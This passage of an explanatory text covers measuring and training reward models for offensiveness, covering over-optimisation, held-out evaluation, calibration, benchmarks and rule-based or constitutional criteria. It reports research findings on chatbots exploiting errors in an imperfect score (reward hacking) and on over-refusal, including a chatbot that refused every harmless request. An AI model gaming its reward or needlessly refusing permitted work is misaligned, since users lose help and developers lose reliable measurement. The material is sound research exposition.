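Gao and colleagues estimate from their formula that splitting a training run into k equal stages, and training a new reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by β × d × log k. Four stages would add 1.39 × β × d. At the distance where a single run would have lost its whole gain, the four-stage run would still score higher than the original policy. But the estimate assumes that every stage works as well as the one before, which is optimistic because the easiest improvements come first. Gao and colleagues didn't test the estimate, and they say it can't hold for an unlimited number of stages.

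By the same formula, new comparisons don't reduce the losses from ordinary noise, which are part of α. They also don't help when annotators prefer the wrong thing, as some ChatGPT users did, or when the question is too narrow. If annotators were asked only which reply is more offensive, they would approve of refusals in every round, so they also have to be asked whether the reply answers the question.

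### Why developers train on the score anyway

Despite these problems, moderate optimisation does reduce harm as people judge it. Welbl and colleagues' annotators rated the detoxified models less toxic, and human judges found that the *Safe RLHF* chatbot gave far fewer harmful replies without becoming less helpful. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score usually rose substantially before it fell.

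The calculations also support modest use of an imperfect score. In the selection example, half of the reward's variance is error, yet choosing the best of sixteen replies still achieves 71 per cent of the improvement that a perfect score would. In the example with rare, large errors, a misjudged reply is chosen only 1.6 per cent of the time. A developer who doesn't use the score avoids these errors but keeps all the offensive replies that the policy writes without it.

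The case is weaker for mild offence. In these studies, people mostly judged text that was plainly toxic or harmful, where good and bad outputs differ by much more than the error in the score. The two skating replies differ much less. If the variance in true inoffensiveness among such replies is a quarter of the variance in the error, four fifths of any apparent improvement will be error. For these replies, a developer should expect the score to stop being useful much sooner, and should have people start checking the outputs correspondingly earlier.

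## How the score is tested against held-out human judgements

Before using an offensiveness score to choose replies or train a chatbot, a developer should find out how often it agrees with people. Developers usually set aside some of the annotators' comparisons before training the reward model and use them only for testing. Pairwise accuracy is the share of these held-out comparisons in which the reward model gives the higher score to the text that the annotator called more offensive. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 50 per cent.

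Accuracy depends only on which score is higher, whereas calibration also depends on the gap between the scores. If one skating reply scores 1 point above the other, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 73 per cent of annotators will call it more offensive. The score is well calibrated at that gap if, across all the test pairs with a gap of about 1, annotators call the higher-scoring reply more offensive roughly 73 per cent of the time. To calculate the expected calibration error, a single number for all the pairs, the developer groups them by predicted percentage, finds how far the prediction is from the result in each group, and averages these differences, giving larger groups more weight.

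Doubling every score leaves accuracy unchanged but turns each prediction of 73 per cent into 88 per cent, so two equally accurate models can differ widely in calibration. A model that gives every text the same score predicts an even split for every pair, which is perfectly calibrated if the two texts appear in random order, but the model can't tell them apart. Calibration matters most to a developer who uses the scores to compare systems, because a chatbot's average score depends on the size of the gaps between scores.

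When the score is used to pick one reply from several, best-of-n accuracy is a more direct test. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) counts a success only if the reward model ranks the best reply above every other. With four replies, guessing succeeds 25 per cent of the time. A model that orders 75 per cent of pairs correctly, with independent mistakes, would succeed only 42 per cent of the time, because it has to get all three comparisons right.

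### What to hold out

The same accuracy figure can support a weak claim or a strong one, depending on what the developer kept out of training.

| Claim about the score | What to keep out of training |
|---|---|
| It predicts new answers about familiar topics | The test comparisons |
| It works on new topics | Every comparison for the test prompts |
| It predicts the judgements of other people | Every answer from the test annotators |
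| It works on another chatbot's replies | Every reply from that chatbot |

Splitting the comparisons at random supports only the claim in the top row. Suppose annotators made ten comparisons of replies to the skater, and eight end up in the training data. The network can then learn that this woman dislikes suggestions that she is frail, and get the other two comparisons right without being able to judge a reply to a man who has taken up chess. For the same reason, a developer using Bai and colleagues' data should keep all the comparisons from a conversation on the same side of the split.

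The developer also needs one set of comparisons for choosing between versions of a reward model and another for the final test. If fifty versions all have a true accuracy of 75 per cent and the developer tests each on 400 pairs, the best will score about 80 per cent by luck, provided their results are independent. Real versions share many of their mistakes, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

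### How high accuracy can go

Suppose that for every pair of texts in the test, 80 per cent of people would call text A more offensive than text B. Two annotators then agree 68 per cent of the time, because both pick A in 64 per cent of cases and both pick B in 4 per cent. The best a model can do is pick A every time. This choice matches a single annotator's answer 80 per cent of the time, and the majority of three annotators 90 per cent of the time.

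| Share of people who would pick A | Two annotators agree | Best possible accuracy, one annotator per pair | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 60% | 65% | 68% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% | 90% | 94% |
| 95% | 91% | 95% | 99% | almost 100% |

An accuracy of 80 per cent could be the best possible or mediocre, depending on the pairs and on how many people judged each one. Adding annotators raises the highest possible accuracy a lot for fairly clear pairs, but not for close ones such as two similarly condescending replies.

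Real tests mix easy and hard pairs, so the agreement rate gives only a range for the ceiling. If annotators agree 68 per cent of the time, the ceiling for predicting one annotator's choice is 80 per cent when all the pairs are equally hard, but only 68 per cent when annotators are unanimous on 36 per cent of the pairs and split evenly on the rest. The 66.5 per cent agreement on harm that Dai and colleagues reported puts the ceiling between 66.5 and 79 per cent, so their cost model's accuracy of 74 to 76 per cent was probably close to the best possible.

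A result of 75 per cent on 400 pairs has a margin of sampling error of about 4 points either way, and cutting that to 1 point takes about 7,200 pairs. The margin is wider if many pairs share a prompt or an annotator, because their results aren't independent.

To compare two reward models, a developer should test them on the same pairs and look at the pairs they order differently. Suppose the first model gets 300 of 400 pairs right and the second gets 312. If they disagree on 100 pairs, the second was right on 56 of those and the first on 44, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. If they disagree on only 20, the split is 16 to 4, which is much stronger evidence that the second model is better.

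### The Jigsaw contest

In 2021 and 2022, Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective API, ran a public contest in ranking comments by toxicity. Das, Saha and Das (2022), who finished 145th out of 2,301, describe the contest in *Which one is more toxic?*. Jigsaw made pairs from about 14,000 comments, and raters marked the more toxic comment in each pair according to their own idea of toxicity. Entrants received about 30,000 of these pairs to check their models. They could also see their results on 5 per cent of the test data, but the final ranking depended on the other 95 per cent, which stayed hidden.

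Jigsaw supplied no training data, so entrants had to turn older datasets into scores. Das and colleagues scored a collection of Wikipedia comments with yes/no labels by adding up points for each label: 12 for severe toxicity, 9 for identity hate, 8 for a threat, 6 for an insult, 5 for obscenity and 4 for plain toxicity. A toxic, obscene insult therefore gets 15 points and a toxic threat gets 12, though many people would rank the threat as worse.

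The winning team combined fifteen models and reached 81.4 per cent. Das and colleagues' results show how little separated that from much simpler methods:

| Model | Training data | Validation pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, a language model already trained on hateful tweets | Wikipedia comments | 61.5% | 80.2% |
| The same model | Ruddit | 61.1% | 79.5% |
| Counts of short letter sequences | Wikipedia comments | 61.0% | 78.6% |
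| Counts of short letter sequences | Tweets with three levels of toxicity | 64.6% | 72.7% |
| Five language models combined | Wikipedia comments and Ruddit | 76% | 80.7% |

A program that only counts sequences of three to five letters came within 3 points of the winner. It can detect a swear word, even a misspelt one, but not the meaning of a sentence. Most of the test pairs must therefore have been easy to order from the words alone, so a high score on them is little evidence that a model could order the two skating replies. Developers should include such a program in their own tests, since a reward model that barely beats it has learned little beyond vocabulary.

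The gap between the validation and test columns is harder to understand. With 30,000 pairs the margin of error is well under 1 point, so chance can't explain a difference of nearly 20. Das and colleagues don't explain it. The two items in each validation pair may have been more alike, or fewer raters may have judged each pair. The paper also describes the scoring in two ways, as agreement with a majority vote and as average agreement with the raters. In the 80 per cent example, switching from majority votes of three to single answers would lower the best possible accuracy by 10 points, so different labelling could explain part of the gap.

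The models also rank differently on the two sets of pairs. The letter counter trained on tweets did better than any other single model in the table on the validation pairs, but was 7.5 points behind RoBERTa on the test pairs. An entrant who relied on the validation pairs could easily have submitted the wrong model. Combining the models raised accuracy by 15 points on the validation pairs but by less than 1 point on the test pairs. The developers chose the combined model's five weights using the validation pairs, but fitting five numbers to 30,000 pairs shouldn't produce such a large gain.

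### When researchers overrule the annotators

Das and colleagues also reviewed the 100 validation pairs in which their best model's scores most strongly contradicted the annotators' judgements. They decided that the annotators were wrong in 68 pairs and the model in 3, and that the two comments were equally toxic in the other 29.

Calling an annotator wrong is odd if toxicity is whatever the annotators judge it to be. It can mean that the annotator misread a comment or misclicked, and would change the answer if asked again, or that most other people would have answered differently. Both are errors even when human judgement defines the attribute. But it can also mean only that the researchers have a different idea of toxicity, and then the mistake may be theirs.

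Slips could explain many of the 68. If three raters judge a clear pair and each slips 5 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong in 0.7 per cent of pairs. That would be about 200 pairs out of 30,000. A good model's scores would strongly contradict the majority on most of them, so they would be among its worst errors. For the same reason, we can learn little from the review about the model's more than 11,000 other errors on these pairs, many of which were probably close calls.

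To find out, the developer could mix the 100 pairs with ordinary ones and show them to ten new annotators, hiding both the original answer and the model's. If nine out of ten agree with the model, the original label was a mistake. If they split evenly, the pair is contested and shouldn't count as an error by either the model or the original annotator. If most of them repeat the original answer, the researchers' standards are unusual. The paper doesn't mention hiding the model's choice from the people who reviewed it, so they may have been inclined to agree with it.

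Researchers who correct labels only where the model disagrees will automatically raise its measured accuracy, because they never look for mistaken labels that happen to match the model's answer. To correct the labels fairly, they also need to check a random sample of those the model agrees with. When annotators apply a written policy, as in the prescriptive approach that Röttger and colleagues describe, a researcher can point to the rule that an annotator misapplied.

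### What public benchmarks test

Benchmarks are public tests that let developers compare reward models on the same data. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first general one. Newer benchmarks test different abilities, and none measures offensiveness on its own.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, mostly unpublished requests from real users, and the model must choose among four replies to each. Models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. RM-Bench tests whether a model's scores reflect differences in content rather than style, and *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports recent results on it. RMB covers 49 kinds of request and uses both pairs and longer lists of replies. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) wrote four replies to each request in different styles, then rewrote the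 request so that only one style suited it.

| Benchmark | Best overall score | That model's score on safety | What the safety part tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 84.1% | 96.7% | Whether a chatbot was right to refuse or comply |
| RM-Bench | 76.1% | 92.4% | Safety judgements that style shouldn't affect |
| RMB | 73.8% | 81.4% on pairs, 68.2% on lists | Degrees of harmlessness in 12 areas, including hate |
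| RMGAP, pairs only | 70.0% | 73.2% | Whether a reply to a harmless request suits the requested style |

The scores in different rows aren't comparable, but the last column explains much of the difference in safety scores. The safety part of RewardBench 2, with a score of nearly 97 per cent, mainly tests whether a reward model recognises when to refuse. Neither skating reply is a refusal, so a high score there doesn't show that a model can choose well between them. RMGAP's safety part contains no harmful requests. One example asks for a definition of armed robbery, in precise legal language for one reader and in casual language for teenagers at a safety workshop.

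The RMB benchmark comes closest to testing for offensiveness because its comparisons can also be between two harmless replies, one better than the other. In scenarios about sex, some reward models got over 70 per cent right and others did worse than chance. Among the ten best models, those that ranked higher for judging helpfulness tended to rank lower for judging harmlessness (a correlation of −0.57). A developer therefore can't use the overall score to choose a model for judging offensiveness.

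GPT-4 produced the labels in the RMB benchmark. When Zhou and colleagues had people judge a sample of pairs, the people agreed with the harmlessness labels 78 per cent of the time. The top model, GPT-4o, matched those labels 81 per cent of the time. A related model may share GPT-4's biases, so a higher score on RMB wouldn't necessarily mean closer agreement with people. On RewardBench, people agreed with 89 per cent of the harmlessness labels, but those pairs set a refusal against a harmful reply, which is a much easier choice.

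RewardBench 2 includes a test worth copying for offensiveness. It uses questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", and checks that the gap in score between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones. Likewise, two polite recipes for lamb should get nearly the same offensiveness score, and any insult should score well above both. Ordinary pairwise accuracy would miss a large gap between the two recipes because it leaves out pairs that people consider equal.

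RMGAP also rewords each request and checks whether the model still ranks the four replies in the same order. If the skater asks "Any tips for a beginner?" instead of "What should I know before I start?", the model should still score the condescending reply as more offensive. The model with the best pairwise accuracy, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, kept the same order across three wordings only 58 per cent of the time. A small language model that had to write out a full ranking did so less than 2 per cent of the time.

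### Does accuracy predict how well the score works?

High accuracy is useful only if it carries over to the developer's intended use of the score. The evidence is discouraging when the score is used to measure chatbots. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 18 chatbots by how highly a reward model scored their replies to 500 everyday requests. One ranking used a private reward model trained on more than five million human comparisons, and the other used the public Skywork model that led on RMGAP. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.25.

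For coding, maths and specialist knowledge, Li and colleagues could check their rankings of chatbots against a public leaderboard based on people's votes. Rankings from the private reward model correlated with the leaderboard at 0.85 to 0.87, and rankings from the public one at 0.25 to 0.54. A reward model that leads a benchmark can therefore still rank chatbots poorly. The paper also reports a calibration error of only 0.01 to 0.03 for preferences between chatbots, but the target percentages came from the reward model's own scores. This error measures how well a statistical summary reproduces the reward model, not whether either matches people.

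Benchmark scores are better at predicting how well a reward model selects replies. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models by having each choose the best of sixteen replies from one chatbot, on tasks such as maths, coding and factual questions. The models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the replies they chose. None of the tasks measured offensiveness, but the result shows that a benchmark can predict best-of-n results when it tests similar abilities. Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy on lists of replies generally predicted such results better than accuracy on pairs.

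Training is a harder case. To study it, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, deliberately reversing a different share of the labels for each. They treated each model in turn as the truth and the other nine as imperfect copies. For each copy, they measured accuracy and the share of the possible improvement that a policy gained by optimising for it. If optimising for the truth would improve the true score by 2 points, and optimising for the copy improves it by 1.5, that share is 75 per cent.

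More accurate copies usually led to better results. The rank correlation between accuracy and results was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. But copies with similar accuracy sometimes led to very different results, and quality fell in some cases as optimisation went on but hardly fell in others. Calibration error barely predicted the results, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06. That makes sense for best-of-n, where only the order of the scores matters.

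These correlations may make accuracy look like a better measure than it is, because reversing labels at random creates scattered errors rather than shared ones. When real annotators all make the same mistake, the test labels contain it too, so a reward model that repeats the mistake is scored as correct.

Wen and colleagues also found that, for best-of-n, accuracy was most informative on pairs of a middling and a poor reply. For reinforcement learning, it was most informative on pairs of a very good and a middling reply, probably because training moves the policy into that range. A test for reinforcement learning therefore needs many pairs like the two skating replies. A test made up of slurs and recipes would be a poor guide to training, since a partly trained chatbot no longer writes slurs.

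Using five replies per prompt instead of two made accuracy slightly more predictive, raising the correlation from about 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and 0.67 for reinforcement learning. Using replies that the policy wrote before training made no consistent difference. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) warns that accuracy on a standard benchmark can mislead if its texts differ from what the policy writes. The two findings are compatible because Wen and colleagues used replies from before training, while the policy's outputs keep changing during it.

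According to Malik and colleagues, Razin and colleagues also found that a reward model's usefulness in training depends on how much its scores vary among replies to the same prompt. Suppose one reward model gives four skating replies offensiveness scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and another gives them 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The two models are equally accurate and rate the same reply best. But reinforcement learning usually changes a reply's probability according to how far its reward is from the average, so the second model would hardly change the policy.

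Some training methods, including the one Chen and colleagues use, divide by the spread of the rewards for each prompt, which removes the difference between these two models. But if four polite lamb recipes score between 0 and 0.03 for offensiveness, dividing by the spread makes these meaningless differences count as much as the difference between a kind reply and an insult.

In Malik and colleagues' training experiments, very poor reward models gave poor results, but beyond a fairly modest level, higher scores made little difference. Reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced policies of about the same quality. It mattered more whether the reward model and the policy came from the same starting model. When they didn't, results dropped sharply, and some of the top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy at all. The same happened when the reward model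 was trained on different kinds of prompts from the policy.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, report that among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after training. One possible reason is that developers had begun to optimise for the benchmark, in which case Goodhart's law would apply to benchmark scores as well as to the reward models' own scores.

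*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic. Its benchmark tests whether a reward model can pick the reply that suits a particular user, and the paper calls it a faithful predictor of results in practice. But across six reward models, the rank correlation between benchmark scores and those results was 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. About a third of random orderings of six models would give a correlation of at least 0.26, and about a quarter would give at least 0.37. The paper reports narrow margins of error for each model's accuracy, based on hundreds of test pairs, but these don't make up for having so few models.

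Ma and colleagues' benchmark beat two older ones, whose correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14, and it did better on measures that give more weight to the top of the ranking. But the comparison favoured the new benchmark, because the language model that judged the final replies used the same personal criteria that the researchers had used to build it.

Together, these studies support using accuracy to reject bad reward models. A reward model that can't order held-out pairs correctly is unlikely to train a good chatbot. Among reward models that pass, a few extra points of accuracy are a weak reason to prefer one, so the developer has to look at how training with each one affects the chatbot.

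### A test for an offensiveness score

The developer should plan the test before collecting training data, because that is the only time to set aside whole prompts, a group of annotators and one chatbot's replies. A reasonable size is 400 pairs, each judged by ten annotators. The resulting 4,000 answers are about a tenth of the number of comparisons Bai and colleagues collected for harmfulness. The developer can use the ten answers per pair to gauge roughly how contested each pair is, estimate the accuracy ceiling, and check calibration against the percentage of annotators who chose each reply.

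At least half of the pairs should be close ones, such as two replies that are both polite on the surface. The rest can include crude insults, harmless texts that mention identity groups, and pairs that people consider equally inoffensive. The developer should report accuracy for each kind separately, next to the ceiling and the accuracy of a simple word counter. A model could reach 85 per cent overall by getting every slur right and guessing at everything else. If the score will be used to choose among replies, annotators should also pick the least offensive of four replies for some prompts. The developer should reword those prompts to see whether the model's choice changes.

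The most important test comes after the developer has used the score for selection or training. The original and the optimised chatbot each answer 400 new prompts, and new annotators see the two answers side by side in random order, without knowing which chatbot wrote which. They say which answer is more offensive and which is more helpful, because a chatbot could avoid giving offence by needlessly refusing to answer. They also say whether each answer is offensive at all, since the optimised chatbot could be less offensive than the original but still unacceptable.

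Human judgements of the optimised chatbot's answers also test the reward model where it is most likely to fail. Suppose the scores imply that annotators will find the optimised chatbot's answer less offensive than the original's 80 per cent of the time, but they do so only 60 per cent of the time. With 400 prompts the margin of error is about 5 points, so the shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance, and much of the apparent improvement comes from errors in the score. Repeating the comparison on copies saved during training shows which copy to keep.

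Four hundred answers are too few to rule out rare failures. If one answer in a thousand is vile, there is a 67 per cent chance that the sample contains none. The developer should therefore also have people read the answers with the lowest offensiveness scores out of many thousands, because errors that training can exploit tend to be found there. Some of those answers will be polite, but others may be refusals, flattery or insults that the reward model has missed. Comparisons of these can go into the next round of training, as long as the developer draws up new prompts for the next test.

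## Written criteria as an alternative to bare comparisons

Learning offensiveness from comparisons makes sense if people can recognise it but can't define it. The rival view is that an ordinary description is good enough if whatever applies it understands ordinary language. Programs once couldn't use an instruction like "Don't talk down to the user", but a language model can now judge whether a reply breaks that rule.

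The condescending reply to the skater mentions her age and suggests that she let someone know where she is. If 80 per cent of annotators find it worse than the kind reply, a reward model trained on their comparisons should score it about 1.4 points higher, but the score won't include a reason. With a written policy, the result depends on the wording. The reply probably passes a rule against insults but fails a rule against implying that people are frail because of their age.

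### Turning criteria into a score

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, wrote 23 short rules for Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that answers questions using web searches. One rule was "Do not make statements which are threatening." The researchers gave each participant a rule, asked them to make the chatbot break it, and then asked whether it had. They trained a reward model on the answers to estimate the probability that the chatbot broke a given rule in a given conversation. To train Sparrow, they averaged this model's results over the rules and combined the average with the score from a second reward model, trained on ordinary human preferences.

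The probability that a reply breaks a rule doesn't measure how offensive the reply is, for the same reason that a yes/no classifier's probability doesn't.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, kept the comparisons but had a language model make them. The work came from Anthropic, which had earlier paid people to compare replies in hostile conversations. Before this step, a chatbot criticised and rewrote its own harmful replies, and the researchers trained a model on the results. The criticisms were often inaccurate, but the rewritten replies were generally less harmful.

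Next, a language model compared pairs of replies, using one of 16 written principles picked at random each time. Under one principle, the better reply is the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The language model might give the kind skating reply an 80 per cent chance of being better, and the reward model learns from that percentage. The researchers used 182,831 machine comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human ones for helpfulness.

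A score learned this way still has no natural zero, and training can still over-optimise a chatbot for it. After too much training, Bai and colleagues' chatbot became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to hostile prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, object that broad principles leave the language model too much freedom to decide what counts as harmful. Their method, developed at OpenAI, breaks a policy into simple statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses language that is insulting". A language model, called the grader, estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the reward is a weighted sum of these probabilities. An offensiveness score could work in the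 same way, as in this invented example:

| Statement about the reply | Weight | Condescending reply | "At your age bones heal more slowly, so wear wrist guards" |
|---|---|---|---|
| It insults the user | 4 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| It implies that the user is frail | 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| It gives a medical reason for mentioning age | −1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Offensiveness score | | 1.75 | 0.29 |

To set the weights, Mu and colleagues had a language model write four replies to each prompt, ranging from ideal to unacceptable. The policy determined their order, and the researchers adjusted the weights so that, where possible, better replies scored at least 1 point higher than worse ones. Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, their loss stops pushing two scores apart once the gap reaches 1 point. Because there are so few weights, fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. The researchers then added the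 resulting score to that of a reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness.

Another approach is to give the model the whole policy each time it labels a text. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two models that work this way. They reason in writing about the policy and the text before labeling the text, and they can apply a policy that wasn't in their training data.

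Some reward models instead write their own criteria for each pair. Chen and colleagues trained a model that first lists the differences between two replies and marks each as important or superficial. It then turns the important ones into criteria, judges both replies on each criterion, and picks a winner. For the skating replies, it might write that one recommends a lesson and the other hints at an accident. The developer can read the model's stated reasons without having to write a policy.

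### Agreement with people

Glaese and colleagues tested whether specific rules against harmful statements work better than a general one. Two people judged each conversation, and their agreement beyond chance was 0.53 on whether the chatbot had broken any specific rule and 0.37 on whether it had broken the general one.

They also trained two classifiers on the same judgements, one that took the rules as input and one that didn't. The classifier with the rules gave a conversation that broke a rule a higher score than one that broke none 85 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the classifier without them. With half the training data, the figures were 81 and 69 per cent. But the classifiers also differed in design, and neither learned from comparisons. The test counted a conversation as harmful only if it broke one of the rules, which may have favoured the classifier that took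 them as input.

Sparrow broke the rule being tested in only 8 per cent of hostile conversations overall, but training didn't reduce violations of the rules closest to offensiveness, those against insults, stereotypes and microaggressions (small, often indirect slights). Glaese and colleagues suggest that one reason was a shortage of data, because they had limited the collection of distressing material to protect participants. Training therefore still needed examples of people applying the rules, even though the rules were written down.

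In Bai and colleagues' tests, people judged the chatbots trained on a language model's comparisons more harmless than those trained on human comparisons. But the researchers told these judges to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The people who supplied the earlier training data had no such instruction and had often rewarded evasion. The result shows that developers can convey a new standard through written principles, but not that the language model judged harm better than people did.

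A separate test used 438 pairs of replies that researchers had ranked for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. When they reasoned step by step, the largest language models were nearly as accurate at picking the higher-ranked reply as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human preferences. Today's language models would probably do better, but the test measured agreement with researchers at one company rather than with the public.

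Mu and colleagues compared three chatbots. One had only been trained to be helpful, another had also learned from people's safety ratings, and the third had also learned from the weighted statements. Members of the research team judged the replies without knowing which chatbot had written them:

| Training | Replies without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
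| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness and weighted statements | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The weighted statements gave the best balance, although their lead of 1.3 points over training for helpfulness alone is just slightly larger than its standard error. The people who rated safety had detailed instructions based on the same policy, so the experiment didn't compare written criteria with bare comparisons. The main difference was whether people or a language model applied the policy.

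The main problem with the human ratings was that too few of them showed a refusal as a bad answer to a harmless question. The first chatbot trained on them refused every harmless request in the test, and the researchers had to add more examples of bad refusals to get the 84.7 per cent in the table. The weighted statements directly lower the reward for a needless refusal, so the score doesn't depend on how many such refusals the annotators saw.

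Mu and colleagues also checked the grader against 518 replies that they had labelled by hand. On insulting language, the largest grader matched their labels 99.2 per cent of the time, and the smallest only 2.0 per cent. Probably few of the replies contained an insult, and the smallest grader answered "yes" to almost all of them. If so, a grader that always answered "no" would have been right about 98 per cent of the time, only slightly less often than the largest grader. On judgmental language, which is closer to condescension, the largest grader was right 91.2 per cent of the time. The researchers had used these same labels to improve the grader's instructions, so its accuracy on new replies may be lower.

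OpenAI reports that the larger of the policy-reading models matched every label in 46.3 per cent of cases when it had to apply several policies to each text at once. A model can score this low even if it is accurate on each policy. If its mistakes were independent, a model that was right 93 per cent of the time on each of ten policies would match all ten only 48 per cent of the time. OpenAI also acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. That is evidence for learning from human judgements when a developer has enough of them, although those classifiers learned from labels rather than comparisons.

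On pairs of general replies where annotators had agreed with each other, Chen and colleagues' model chose the same reply as the annotators 77.7 per cent of the time. A version rewarded only for the right choice matched them 75.1 per cent of the time, but it made right choices for the wrong reasons at a rate of 22.5 per cent, against 4.6 per cent for the full method. A plausible explanation from a reward model is therefore weak evidence that it judged the replies on sensible grounds. Another language model wrote the reasons that counted as right, so even the lower rate doesn't establish that the model shared the annotators' reasons.

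Explaining a choice also doesn't guarantee a better one. On the safety part of RewardBench, Chen and colleagues' best model scored 86.0 per cent, and JudgeLRM, a reasoning model from 2025, scored 77.8. Two older reward models that give only a number, ArmoRM and SteerLM, scored 90.5 and 92.8. Chen and colleagues' model did better than both on the chat part of RM-Bench. That test is more like choosing between the skating replies, although it doesn't measure offensiveness either.

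None of these studies tests a written policy and a comparison-trained offensiveness score on the same held-out human judgements. Anyone who ran that test would have to choose what to ask the annotators. Asking which reply offends them more would favour a model trained on answers to that question, while asking them to apply the developer's policy would favour a model that can read the policy.

### Changing the standard

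Suppose the developer launches a version of the chatbot for people who enjoy being teased, where the remark about the skater's age is acceptable. The old data contain 1,000 comparisons of the condescending reply with the kind one, and annotators picked the condescending reply as more offensive in 800. Under the new standard, they would pick it in 200 of 1,000. If the developer added 1,000 new comparisons to the old ones, each reply would be picked half the time, and the reward model would score them equally. To get a ranking that fits the new standard, the developer has to discard or relabel the old data, or include the chatbot version for each comparison in the reward model's input.

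With weighted statements, the developer can change which replies the chatbot sends by adjusting a single weight. Suppose the chatbot withholds replies that score above 1. Cutting the weight on implied frailty from 2 to 0 lowers the condescending reply's score from 1.75 to 0.15, so the chatbot can send it.

Such a change can make the standard too strict. Raising the same weight from 2 to 4 increases the score of the doctor's remark about bones from 0.29 to 1.49, and the chatbot now withholds useful medical advice. But the developer can see which statement caused this. Changing the weight on medical reasons from −1 to −2 lowers the remark's score to 0.54 and leaves the condescending reply at 3.30.

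Developers can update a model that reads a written policy by changing the policy, which is quicker than retraining a fixed classifier, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. These models are slower to run, however, and OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to decide which texts to send to its own internal version. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the approach for subtle subjects, for developers with few labelled examples, and for cases where a good explanation matters more than speed.

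A new policy changes a filter immediately, but a chatbot already trained on the old score needs more training, whether its reward came from rules or comparisons. The developer also needs new human judgements to check that the language model applies the new wording as intended.

### What people leave out of a policy

Critics can read written principles and object to them, as they can with guidelines for annotators. Bai and colleagues argue that nobody can grasp the combined effect of tens of thousands of preference labels, even if a company publishes them.

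Comparisons can also teach a model rules that nobody would put in a policy, such as treating any mention of gay people as offensive. Annotators' assumptions can cause less obvious harm. In one of Mu and colleagues' experiments, some annotators favoured answers about self-harm that gave an American suicide hotline number, which wouldn't have helped users elsewhere.

Written criteria don't remove prejudice from the language model that applies them. The model may be more likely to call a sentence insulting if it is in African American English, even when the criteria don't mention dialect. Mu and colleagues warn that replacing human feedback with a language model's can magnify the model's biases, and they recommend measuring those biases and combining the model's feedback with human data.

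Comparisons can capture more than written criteria because people notice more than they can list in advance. Someone writing a policy against insults might not think of "You look almost like someone who can skate". When Glaese and colleagues asked participants to provoke any kind of harm, at least 19 of 566 conversations revealed harms that the specific rules didn't cover. These harms all involved misinformation or dangerous information rather than insults, but a list of insults is also unlikely to be complete.

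A broader rule, such as "Do not belittle the user", covers the remark about skating only if the language model recognises it as belittling. Narrower wording is easier to apply but covers less. Mu and colleagues say their method suits behaviour that can be broken into clear, easily judged statements and is harder to use for subjective qualities such as good writing. Some forms of offensiveness, such as threats, are fairly easy to describe, but others, such as condescension, are not.

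Developers can combine both methods, as in Sparrow and the weighted statements. For offensiveness, rules could cover threats and slurs, while comparisons rank the replies that pass. The developer could also look for texts that break no rule but that the comparison-trained model scores as highly offensive. The rules may have a gap, as with "You look almost like someone who can skate", or the reward model may have learned a prejudice, as with "My neighbour is a lesbian mechanic who has a shell collection". The scores would look the same in both cases, so a person has to read the texts to decide whether to correct the rules or the reward model.
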